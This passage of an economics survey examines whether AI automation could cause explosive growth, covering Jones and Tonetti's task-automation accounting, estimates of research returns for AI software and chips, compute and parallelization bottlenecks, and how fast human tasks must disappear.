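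Jones and Tonetti then imagine that machines had continued to improve at this pace after 1950 but had never taken over another task. The tasks that machines already did in 1950 would have become so cheap that capital would have received almost none of the income in 2023, rather than the 42 percent it actually received. The machines' large lead is weighted by that share, so it would have added almost nothing to growth. At least 87 percent of productivity growth would have disappeared.

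The same exercise gives smaller numbers for individual industries, partly because most of the data start later. If automation had stopped in 1987, the computer industry would have lost 20 percent of its productivity growth, retail and software 50 percent each, and car making 57 percent.

### How firm the 87 percent is

The figure changes a good deal with σ, and even more with the speed of automation.

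| Private business, 1950–2023 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and other sources, at most (% a year) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Lead of machines, at least (points a year) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Growth lost without further automation, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | no figure given |

Past automation matters less when σ is lower, even though the weak links bind more tightly. When σ is low, moving workers onto fewer tasks raises measured labour productivity by less, so people's own improvement has to explain more of the growth. A loss of 134 percent means that productivity would have fallen without further automation. This is hard to believe, and it suggests that a σ of 0.5 does not fit well with the measured speed of automation.

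The last column is more worrying because machines improved hardly any faster than people if ChatGPT overestimated the speed of automation by a factor of two. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in this case, but the loss their method can establish is at most the capital share times the gap between the two rates of improvement, which would be only a few percent of productivity growth. The claim that automation drove most growth since 1950 thus depends on ChatGPT's estimates of how much work machines did in years such as 1957. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called these estimates the "weak link" of their results. In March they still had no margin of error for the estimates, though they planned to repeat the exercise many times to get one.

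They also assume that machines tend to take over tasks with above-average labour costs. They base this on the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that chess and long calculations are hard for people but easy for machines, while the reverse is true of walking and seeing. If firms had automated tasks with low labour costs, the figures in the table would no longer be guaranteed minimums.

Even with these doubts, the accounting helps explain how the American capital share could stay fairly stable while machines took over so much work. When σ is below 1, automating a new task raises the capital share, while improving existing machines lowers it because the tasks they do become cheap. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu showed in 2024 that these effects can balance, so that growth stays steady while automation is far from complete.

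### Two versions of the future

The second half of the paper uses these results to simulate the future. Firms spend fixed fractions of output on research and new capital, with 20 percent going to capital. Research produces ideas with λ = 1 and φ = −2, so r is 0.33. Ideas improve machines a lot but people by only 0.5 percent a year. As machines improve and wages rise, machines become cheaper than people for one task after another. Research in this model uses the same mix of inputs as everything else, so automating production also automates research.

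Jones and Tonetti call the feedback between automation and research a flywheel, and they model it under two scenarios. In the first, AI continues the pattern of the whole private business sector since 1950. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| March 2026 version | Past pattern continues | Everything improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
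| Lead of machines (points a year) | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Human tasks that switch each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Infinite income if every task can be automated | far in the future | around 2060 |

In the first version, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be if growth had stayed at 2 percent. The feedback strength in this version is 0.95, just below the threshold. If people always keep a tiny remainder of the tasks, growth eventually heads towards 19 percent a year, but it takes a very long time to get close.

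The second version reaches a singularity, but its date should be read with care because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual US rate. In the simulation, even an economy improving like the computer industry takes about 40 years to eliminate its weak links. If that period began in 2027, the same path would lead to a singularity in the late 2060s.

The numbers have changed between drafts. In January 2026, the slow version had income 19 percent above trend in 2060 and a feedback strength above 1. By March, the gain was 13 percent and the feedback strength was below 1. The slow version had therefore crossed the threshold for explosive growth within ten weeks, though growth over the next few decades had barely changed. Jones showed somewhat higher figures in a talk at Stanford in May. In the slow version, the starting growth rate was the same as in March,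 and each later rate marked on the slides was 0.1 percentage points higher. In the fast version, growth in 2040 rose from 9.6 to 13 percent. Jones and Tonetti issued a further draft as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper on 23 November.

### Three endings

Historical data on how fast machines have taken over tasks can't show whether machines will one day do the last few percent, so Jones and Tonetti simulate three possibilities.

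With full automation, wages eventually rise enough to make machines cheaper at every task. Production then no longer uses labour, capital receives all income, and growth explodes. According to Pablo Balsinde's summary (2026) of a talk the two economists gave in February, their numbers at the time implied that income would become infinite in about two centuries in this case.

In the simulation with incomplete automation, people always do 3 percent of tasks. Growth accelerates at first but later slows to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve at their own tasks. This is an extreme form of Baumol's cost disease, in which spending shifts towards whatever improves most slowly. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, so its price rises relative to that of factory goods. In the simulation, machine-made things become practically free, people spend almost everything on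 the remaining human work, and capital's share of income falls to zero. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may still do for decades include caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

In the case between these two, machines never do everything, but the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero. The capital share stays near its present level, about 36 percent, while growth keeps rising. Whether growth rises without limit depends on the feedback strength, which is below 1 in the slow version and about 2 in the fast one. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, found something similar in a model where firms automate tasks by collecting data. In their model, if the economy eventually becomes fully automated, the last stretch of automation is always slow, yet growth still explodes.

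In the slow version, the three paths are almost identical for the first 75 years, so people living then could not tell from growth statistics which ending was coming. If automation continues at its past speed, whether AI can ever do *every* task therefore has almost no effect on the forecast for this century. In the fast version, it starts to matter around the middle of the century.

AI could still be important under the slow forecast. In the published essay, Jones writes that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest a baseline of 4 to 5 percent, which would be more than twice the usual rate for a rich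 country.

### Could AI automate the remaining tasks much faster?

Both simulations base the pace of automation on historical data, and the main criticism is that AI will exceed that pace. The Bayesian Investor blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that earlier machines each did one job, while AI systems now learn skills that carry over from one task to another. This change is too recent to appear in Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023. The post predicts that robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

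In the model, as long as the capital share is steady, income per person grows by people's own improvement plus 1/(1−σ) times the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. For growth of 30 percent a year, that share would have to be about 20 percent, roughly twelve times the rate since 1950. The number of tasks left to people would then halve every three and a half years. Automation could easily be that fast if general-purpose robots arrived around 2030 and spread quickly. The post and the paper can therefore disagree this widely about growth while agreeing on most of the model. Jones, with Korinek and other colleagues, has also considered such speeds. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15 percent.

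The post supports its date with measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, showing that these systems can complete longer and longer tasks. Its weakest step is the claim that this pattern will extend to physical work, since most of the tasks on Jones and Tonetti's list involve hands, bodies or other people's trust. Jones's examples suggest that getting from a working demonstration to full automation can take a long time. Self-driving cars completed a desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005, and two decades later most cars still had drivers. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are more of them today and they earn more, because they do other things besides reading scans. Both examples involve narrow systems, however, and the post argues that general ones will behave differently.

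Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the structure of the model. Coey writes that growth economists would have recognised all its parts ten years ago and that nothing in it is specific to AI. A single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks together, though firms have a strong incentive to direct research at the tasks that hold them back. In the model, a company that could make large profits by automating elderly care can't focus its research on that task. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI systems that speed up the development of better AI. Coey also doubts that λ and φ will keep their past values if AI helps researchers search old work and choose better experiments.

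Coey also suggests adding digital workers as a separate kind of labour that firms can buy. This changes less than it seems to, because in Jones and Tonetti's model a machine that can do a task already replaces a worker completely, and firms can already buy more machines. Digital workers would raise growth only if they could do tasks that other machines can't, so growth would still depend on how fast the remaining human tasks are automated.

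Coey's more serious point is that the model gives each task entirely to people or entirely to machines, so a better computer never makes a person better at a human task. But a nurse with an AI assistant may look after more patients, and an electrician with one may find a fault sooner. The weak links would then improve faster than 0.5 percent a year without being automated. That would raise growth even in the scenario where people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, because growth there eventually depends only on how fast those tasks improve. Coey has not built a model with these changes and grants that proposing them is much easier than working them out.

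The Bayesian Investor post also claims that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck. That is true if the economy can increase the supply of everything that remains, as it can with robots. But the post predicts other limits after 2030, such as energy, and the formula for infinite automation applies to any bottleneck, human or not. If energy made up 5 percent of costs and its supply could not grow, infinitely good machines for everything else would raise output 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3, the same as if people had kept tasks with that share of costs.

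## How quickly returns to research diminish

Advocates and sceptics of explosive growth use nearly the same value of r for the whole economy. Erdil and Besiroglu set it at 0.32, and Jones and Tonetti at 0.33. Computer chips and AI software have improved far faster than the rest of the economy. Economists infer higher values of r from that history, and these values lower the automation threshold from 65 percent of tasks to 13 percent. Whether AI software could keep accelerating without help from the wider economy depends almost entirely on r.

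### Dividing one growth rate by another

On a balanced path, technology grows r times as fast as research input. The simplest estimate therefore comes from measuring both growth rates over a long period and dividing:

r = growth rate of technology / growth rate of research input

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r from US data that Bloom and colleagues had collected. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research input by 5.15 percent, so r is about 0.27. The more familiar estimate of 0.32 comes from Bloom and colleagues' own, slightly different calculation, with λ set to 1.

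For chips, the same division gives almost 5, the value behind the 13 percent threshold.

This method can't separate λ from φ. The US figures fit λ = 1 with φ = −2.1 and λ = 0.5 with φ = −0.56 equally well, since r is 0.32 in both cases. More years of data hardly help, because research and productivity rose almost in lockstep. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of US data contain about as much information on the two exponents as three independent observations would. As a result, estimates in older studies vary widely. In those that *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists, they run from 0.10 to 0.85 for one exponent and from 0.02 to 1.44 for the other. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation that needs both numbers for software, uses an r of 1.25 and a λ of 0.4 to derive a φ of 0.68, but then uses 0.14 for λ in its next step. The automation thresholds depend only on r,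 though λ and φ also affect how fast growth changes along the way.

Even the estimate of r for the US economy, 0.32, is uncertain. When Erdil and colleagues fitted a full statistical model to the same data, they got about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06 if λ is positive. But in 6 of 100 resampled versions of the data, λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. They conclude that the data provide only weak evidence that research, measured this way, affects productivity at all. People who accept 0.32 do so partly because they find the theory behind it plausible. An r of 0.25 would raise the one-sector threshold from 65 to 71 percent.

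### What counts as research

Most of the difficulty in measuring research productivity comes from its denominator, research input. Bloom and colleagues measured US research input by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. They also wanted to study artificial light, which has good price data, but they could not determine whose research to count because better generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all made light cheaper.

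Estimates of r for AI have the same problem. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by the research group Epoch AI, estimated r for language models by counting papers on natural language processing. That count leaves out computer vision research, which contributed a great deal to the "residual connections" used in the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Company laboratories also borrow from universities, where research has probably grown more slowly, so counting only the laboratories' research makes r too low. Suppose software efficiency and research in the laboratories both triple each year, which makes r equal to 1. If the wider pool of research that the laboratories draw on only doubles each year, the true r is about 1.6.

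Leaving out computing power, or compute, has the opposite effect. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, so chips are as much a research input as salaries are. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT, staff grew by a factor of 2.3 a year, spending on compute by 3.7 and software efficiency by 3. Growth rates this large have to be compared as logarithms, which are 0.85 for staff, 1.3 for compute and 1.1 for software. Dividing software by staff alone gives 1.1/0.85, or an r of 1.3, which is above the threshold of 1. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. Weighted this way, research input grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15, and r falls to 0.96, just below the threshold.

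The numerator, productivity growth, can be wrong too, because economists don't observe it directly. They calculate it by subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from output growth. Erdil and colleagues cite two estimates for China after 1978, one of 3.6 percent a year and one near zero, which differ mainly because they use different GDP figures. With the lower estimate, r for China would be about zero.

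Dividing growth rates also assumes that technology has had time to adjust to the growth of research. AI laboratories have expanded greatly since late 2022, and if software progress is still speeding up in response, the ratio understates r.

### Estimates for AI software

Computer chess has the best data. The open-source program Stockfish improved steadily between 2013 and 2024, and its developers tracked its playing strength throughout. Erdil and colleagues converted strength into efficiency by treating a gain of roughly 99 rating points as a halving of the computation needed to play equally well. They found an r of about 0.8, which is below the threshold. Forethought lists their other results as about 1.4 for recognising images in the ImageNet collection, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for automated problem solvers. The average of "about 1" for software therefore covers estimates that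 differ by a factor of about four.

Ho and Whitfill use paper counts to estimate r for three areas of AI: computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates are above 1, but the ranges are very wide and extend below 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sets r at exactly 1, on the grounds that software efficiency, staff and research compute have all roughly tripled each year.

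Newer estimates of software progress are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) lists a 2024 estimate that software efficiency triples each year. A December 2025 study by Anson Ho and others puts the gain at sixfold a year. The Epoch article's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the truth is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table shows what each estimate would imply if research input grew as it did at OpenAI.

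| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 0.96 |
| 6-fold | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 50-fold | 4.6 | 3.4 |

On this evidence, r could easily be 1.5 or 2. But all these measurements depend on how much compute companies used to train their models, and companies have published little about that since 2024. If outsiders have overestimated the training compute of recent models, software has improved faster than their estimates imply, and r is higher.

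The measurements may also track the wrong kind of efficiency. Most concern how much compute it takes to train a model of a given ability. But the number of AI researchers a company can run on its chips depends on inference, the compute needed to use a trained model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether research brings similar returns in both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* tries to measure inference efficiency from the falling price of getting a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. It pools this with three estimates for training and gets a 2.5-fold gain each year. Comparing that gain with staff growth alone puts r just under 1.1.

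A more serious doubt is whether research caused the progress. A tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, almost a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out less than six years earlier. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe, given how similar the two models look. Better training data probably explain part of the gain, and larger training runs may explain another part. In one set of experiments that the article describes, the Transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older design in very small training runs, and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times as large. After the Transformer was invented, companies could therefore gain efficiency for years by buying more chips. Dividing all of that gain by research input treats it as the result of research, which makes r too high.

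The size of this effect is uncertain, because the experiments used far less compute than modern models do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites the same work as finding that gains in the first stage of training were 1.5-fold a year in small runs and 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale. With staff and compute as inputs, these gains would imply values of r of about 0.35 and 0.8. The paper also suggests that researchers may have looked for methods that work well in large runs because their employers kept buying more chips. If their employers could no longer add chips, researchers might look for other methods and find them.

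### How far the thresholds move

The four-sector condition weights AI software and chips each by its own r, and general research by r/(1−α). With the rest of the condition unchanged, machines must take over the following share of tasks in every sector.

| r for software | r for chips | r for general research | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.32 | 13% |
| 1.8 | 5 | 0.32 | 12% |
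| 0.3 | 5 | 0.32 | 15% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.32 | 18% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 28% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.25 | 37% |

The disagreement over r for software matters little for the economy as a whole. Nearly doubling it lowers the threshold by one percentage point, while lowering r for chips from 5 to 1 more than doubles the threshold.

There are good reasons to lower the figure for chips somewhat, though some steps in Forethought's adjustment are guesswork. Forethought notes that the 5 counts every input to chip research, including equipment. If human work makes up only 60 percent of those inputs, doubling the workforce alone gives an r of about 3. Forethought then doubles this because better chips also make it possible to train more capable models, and cuts it to about 4 because the easy improvements have gone. It lowers r again, by an unspecified amount, because experts say current chip technology is nearing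 physical limits, but still judges r to be comfortably above 1.

If only software research is automated, the threshold depends entirely on software's r. Machines must do a share of that research equal to 1/r, which is 71 percent at an r of 1.4 and 56 percent at 1.8. At an r of 0.96, the loop fades out even with full automation.

A feedback loop that fades out can still produce large gains. Under full automation, the successive gains from a 1 percent improvement add up to 25 percent if r is 0.96, but only 1.4 percent if r is 0.3.

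### Do AI researchers need more chips?

These calculations assume that research input grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers. If AI software improves while the stock of chips stays the same, a laboratory gains researchers but no hardware for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill therefore multiply r by labour's share of research input, about one third, which lowers their value from 0.96 to 0.3. With a sixfold yearly gain in software efficiency, r is about 0.5, and with a tenfold gain it is about 0.7. It exceeds 1 only near the top of Epoch AI's range, at a fiftyfold gain.

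This correction assumes that better software doesn't reduce the compute that experiments need. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that it has done so in the past. If a company needs half as much compute to train a model of a given size and quality, it can run twice as many such experiments on the same chips. If the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as software improves, the correction disappears and r returns to its full value. But researchers report that many ideas work in small models and fail in large ones. Testing those ideas requires training runs nearly as large as the biggest ones, and companies tend to use any compute they free up to make the biggest runs bigger.

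If a laboratory had unlimited AI researchers but a fixed number of chips, the amount of research it could do would depend on σ between labour and compute. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a common formula, equivalent to a σ of 0.83, and finds that progress could become at most about 30 times as fast. This follows from the ceiling formula for weak links. With compute at half of costs, unlimited labour multiplies research by 2^5, or 32. At σ = 0.5, the same formula gives a factor of only 2.

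*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. If a laboratory easily replaces researchers with chips when chips get cheaper, σ is high. In one version of the model, labour and compute are good substitutes. In another, which accounts for the need to scale experiments with the size of the largest models, each is nearly useless without the other. Data from four companies over ten years are not enough to determine which version is right.

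If labour and compute are strong complements, a fixed stock of chips eventually caps research input. Software progress can then accelerate only if φ is greater than 1, which means that existing knowledge alone makes new discoveries come faster and faster. In a forum post about the same work, Whitfill and Wu call this possible but fairly implausible.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists ways around the compute limit, such as predicting results in large models from small ones, choosing approaches that need less compute, and finding improvements that need no experiments. A laboratory with rising income can also buy more chips. The compute objection is therefore much stronger against a loop that runs on software alone than against one that includes chip production and the rest of the economy.

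### A million researchers at once

Standard models account for duplicated work through λ, but they don't limit how much research can happen at the same time. If λ is 0.5, multiplying the number of researchers by a thousand makes progress about 32 times as fast, and multiplying it by a million makes progress 1,000 times as fast. The models therefore imply that enough researchers could make any discovery in five minutes.

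Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. He gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers can do it in ten minutes, since they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. AI research has similar delays, because a training run consists of calculations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once but don't make any single run finish sooner. A million AI researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results.

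Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research input can be useful at a given time. Better tools, which he calls parallelization technology, raise this ceiling. Examples include a simulator that lets a factory test many changes at once and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as research input grows, the usual conclusions hold. If it improves more slowly but still faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

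Past values of r aren't enough to tell which case applies. Human research grew slowly, so Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers usually limited progress more than the difficulty of organising them did. The estimates of r therefore come from a period when the ceiling rarely mattered. AI researchers may be easier to coordinate, since each copy starts with the same knowledge and can share its files immediately. But the copies also make the same mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

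Trammell still thinks that automated research would probably lead to an explosion. His argument weakens forecasts of when it will happen more than forecasts that it will happen at all. The argument also helps only one side of the debate over r, because if r is below 1, a software loop fades out with or without a ceiling.

### Better researchers instead of more

Nearly all these models treat AI researchers as interchangeable, so that only their number matters. Ho and Whitfill point out that accounting for ability could raise or lower r. If smarter AI systems are much better at research, r may be higher than estimated. But if the output of research includes intelligence as well as efficiency, that output has probably grown more slowly than the efficiency figures imply, which lowers r.

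*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* attempts a version that includes ability, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Tripling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only when those 7 points also triple the amount of effective research, or about 15 percent more research per point. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. The index had risen by about 16 points since early 2025, when the gains were close to zero, so each point raised productivity by about 9 percent. The paper concludes that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, and that the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate.

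That conclusion depends heavily on r being 1. If software efficiency grows sixfold a year and research input still triples, r is 1.6 and the requirement falls from 15 percent to about 9 percent, almost exactly what the survey implies. If efficiency grows tenfold, the requirement falls to 7 percent, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. But research input may have grown faster than threefold, which would make r lower. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months.

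### Growth without a singularity

Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, accepts that AI research could speed up further AI research but argues that a true singularity is harder to reach than economic models suggest. In those models, the speed of progress is proportional to a power of A, and any power above 1 gives a singularity. Ord shows that this result depends on the choice of formula. If progress is instead proportional to A × log A, the growth rate keeps rising forever, but A stays finite at every date. Ord admits that this case is narrow. It could arise if the number of AI researchers grows with A while each one's contribution grows only with the logarithm of their number.

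The time each round of improvement takes is a bigger obstacle. Economic models treat feedback as continuous, but a real AI system has to be designed, trained and deployed before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, even a day, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so a singularity is impossible however large the improvements are.

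The generation time must also shrink quickly enough. If the second round takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on, the total time still grows without limit. If the first round takes a year and each later round is 10 percent shorter than the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into ten years. But if no round can take less than a month, they reach that minimum after 24 rounds, or about nine years. If each round doubles efficiency, AI software is by then about 17 million times as efficient as at the start, and its efficiency doubles every month from then on. This is exponential growth at a constant rate, but the gain is still 4,000-fold each year.

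Ord's result matters less than it seems to for forecasts of explosive growth, meaning 30 percent a year, because growth at that rate does not require a singularity. A minimum generation time would matter if it were long, as it is for much of the physical economy. Ord notes that developing a successor to the machines that now print the most advanced chips could take decades, while developing a better way of training models might take months.

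Ord's argument also implies that an r above 1 over the past few years is evidence for an explosion but not proof, because r may fall later and whether growth becomes infinite depends on all later values. Small errors in r make a large difference near the threshold of 1, and the estimates for software are both close to 1 and very rough.

### Measurements that would settle r

The companies that build AI already have much of the missing information. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks them to publish how much compute they used to train models after 2024, which would make it possible to measure the growth of software efficiency precisely. It also asks how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI systems that do research. There are no public figures for the last of these. Staff numbers that separate researchers from other employees would also help, since most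 estimates of research input rely on total headcount.

These figures would narrow the range for past r but would not show whether AI researchers need more chips, which can change r for a software-only loop by a factor of three. Ho and Whitfill propose giving different researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many useful improvements they find. A cheaper version would use AI agents as the researchers. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

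Measuring how much progress came from larger training runs would require training old and new designs at several sizes and comparing the gains. Trammell suggests testing the limits of parallel work by giving ever larger teams of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time, and finding the point at which extra agents only repeat each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how fast that point moves. Ord proposes that laboratories report their generation times.

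Most of these proposals concern AI software, although the threshold for the whole economy depends far more on chips. A better estimate for chips would need separate figures for researchers and equipment, and would need to give most weight to recent years, when improvements have become harder. For software, one of the most informative tests is to check whether a discovery from small experiments still works at the largest scale. This is also the hardest test to arrange, because it takes a training run of that size, which only a few companies can afford.

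## How many tasks are automated, and how well they substitute for one another

Returns to research determine how much technology improves when research input rises. How much research and output rise with automation depends jointly on the share of tasks automated, f, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. At σ = 1, automating 13 percent of tasks can be enough for explosive growth. When σ is below 1, no fixed share short of full automation is enough, because the tasks left to people cap output. But output can grow a great deal before it reaches that cap. If machines take over most tasks quickly, growth could exceed 30 percent a year for a decade or more.

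### How large a surge can be

To illustrate permanent weak links, tasks that are never automated and so limit output, Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which machines take over tasks that make up 95 percent of costs and can then do them in unlimited amounts. Output rises by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. That is 3.6-fold at their σ of 0.3, but about 100-fold at 0.61, the value that Epoch AI uses in its GATE model.

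The growth rate then depends on how long the change takes.

| Machines do 95% of tasks without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| **People stay in their old tasks** | | |
| Total rise in output | 3.6-fold | 100-fold |
| Growth if spread over 10 years | 14% a year | 58% a year |
| Growth if spread over 30 years | 4% a year | 17% a year |
| **People move to the remaining tasks** | | |
| Total rise in output | 72-fold | 2,000-fold |
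| Growth if spread over 10 years | 53% a year | 114% a year |
| Growth if spread over 30 years | 15% a year | 29% a year |

The lower half of the table is based on the generous assumptions that accountants and drivers become as good at the remaining work as the people already doing it, that retraining takes no time, and that all existing equipment also moves to the remaining tasks. Each of those tasks therefore gets twenty times its old inputs. Even so, growth stays just below 30 percent a year if the change takes thirty years.

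Erdil and Besiroglu use a calculation of this kind as a separate argument for explosive growth. Economists distinguish a growth effect, which raises the growth rate permanently or for a very long time, from a level effect, which raises output once. A large level effect can also push growth above 30 percent a year if it happens quickly. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, machines take over 90 percent of tasks, σ is 0.5, and the freed inputs move to the remaining tasks, so output rises 100-fold. This would count as explosive growth if it took less than about 17 and a half years, which is how long an economy growing by 30 percent a year takes to grow 100-fold.

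They consider this argument less robust than their other two, partly because it assumes unlimited machine work. If AI adds only nine times the existing input to each task, output can rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

This limit matters more when σ is high. In the 95 percent example, suppose people stay in their current tasks and machines do ten times as much work in theirs. At σ = 0.3, output rises 3.5-fold, almost to the ceiling. At σ = 0.61, it rises only about 8-fold. With a thousand times as much machine work, it rises 75-fold, still well short of 100. An economy with a high σ has much more to gain from automation, but it has to build far more machines to realize that gain.

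### How fast people's tasks must disappear

A surge can continue if machines keep taking over new tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, contrasts Jones and Tonetti's model with one by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. In the latter, fast enough automation allows a singularity despite weak links.

The required speed follows from the production function. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, derive a formula for output in which people do only the tasks that machines can't. Without constants, it is

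Y^(−p) = f^(1/σ) × M^(−p) + (1−f)^(1/σ) × L^(−p), where p = (1−σ)/σ

M is machine labour, including AI workers, and L is human labour. When σ is below 1, the larger of the two terms on the right limits output. Adding AI workers shrinks the first term, but the second shrinks only if there are more people or fewer tasks left for them to do.

Dividing the second term by the first shows when people's tasks become the bottleneck. Once f is close to 1, the ratio depends on

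(1−f) × (M/L)^(1−σ)

If this product keeps growing, people's tasks eventually limit output. To prevent that, the share of tasks left to people must shrink fast enough:

rate at which 1−f shrinks ≥ (1−σ) × (growth of AI labour − growth of human labour)

At σ = 0.5, the share of tasks left to people must shrink at least half as fast as AI labour grows relative to human labour. If AI labour per person rises a hundredfold, that share must fall at least tenfold, say from 10 percent to 1 percent, and after another hundredfold rise it must be down to 0.1 percent. The share never has to reach zero, but it must keep falling towards it.

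Past automation was slow by this measure. At σ = 0.3 and the historical rate of 1.7 percent of remaining tasks a year, people's tasks become the bottleneck if machine labour grows more than about 2.4 percent a year faster than human labour. Automating fast enough to avoid this bottleneck doesn't guarantee an explosion, because the feedback between machines and research must also be strong enough. If growth does accelerate, AI labour grows faster every year, so automation has to keep speeding up to avoid the bottleneck.

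The condition assumes that people can move freely to the tasks that remain. When only 0.1 percent of tasks are left, the entire human workforce would be doing them. If people instead stay in their old occupations and stop working when machines replace them, the factor (1−σ) becomes (1−σ)/σ, which makes the condition much stricter.

| σ | Required fall in the human share of tasks for each tenfold rise in AI labour per person, if people can move | The same, if people can't move |
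|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5-fold | 215-fold |
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.61 | 2.5-fold | 4.5-fold |

At σ = 0.3, explosive growth is hard to sustain unless displaced workers can do the remaining jobs. Some will probably move into those jobs, but an unemployed programmer may not become a good electrician.

### Does the list of human tasks end?

The share of tasks left to people can shrink by a constant fraction forever, or it can reach zero on a definite date. Korinek and Suh examine both possibilities. They divide jobs into small tasks, such as reading the expressions on students' faces or marking one answer in a problem set, and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. As computing power grows, the maximum complexity of the tasks machines can do rises at a steady exponential rate.

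If human tasks have no maximum complexity, there may always be harder ones left to automate. Korinek and Suh assume that the distribution of task complexity has a long tail, so machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. If complexity has a maximum, machines eventually pass it, and every task is automated.

Their simulations use a σ of 0.5.

| Scenario | What happens to people's tasks | Growth of output |
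|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks switch each year, forever | about 2% a year |
| Full automation in 20 years | none left after year 20 | rises to 18% a year |
| Full automation in 5 years | none left after year 5 | rises to 18% a year, sooner |

The first growth rate follows from the speed of automation. When people's tasks limit output, the economy grows at the automation rate divided by (1−σ), which here is 1 percent divided by 0.5, or 2 percent. The 18 percent rate comes from Korinek and Suh's assumptions that, once machines can do everything, each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year and technology doesn't improve. Growth then depends directly on the 50-cent figure and on how willing households are to save. The resulting rate is high but constant, and it is below the 30 percent threshold.

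With these numbers, the number of machines can grow by 18 percent a year, so the threshold in the speed condition is 0.5 × 18, or 9 percent. If machines take over more than 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the economy approaches 18 percent growth even though people always have some tasks left. Below 9 percent, growth depends on the speed of automation.

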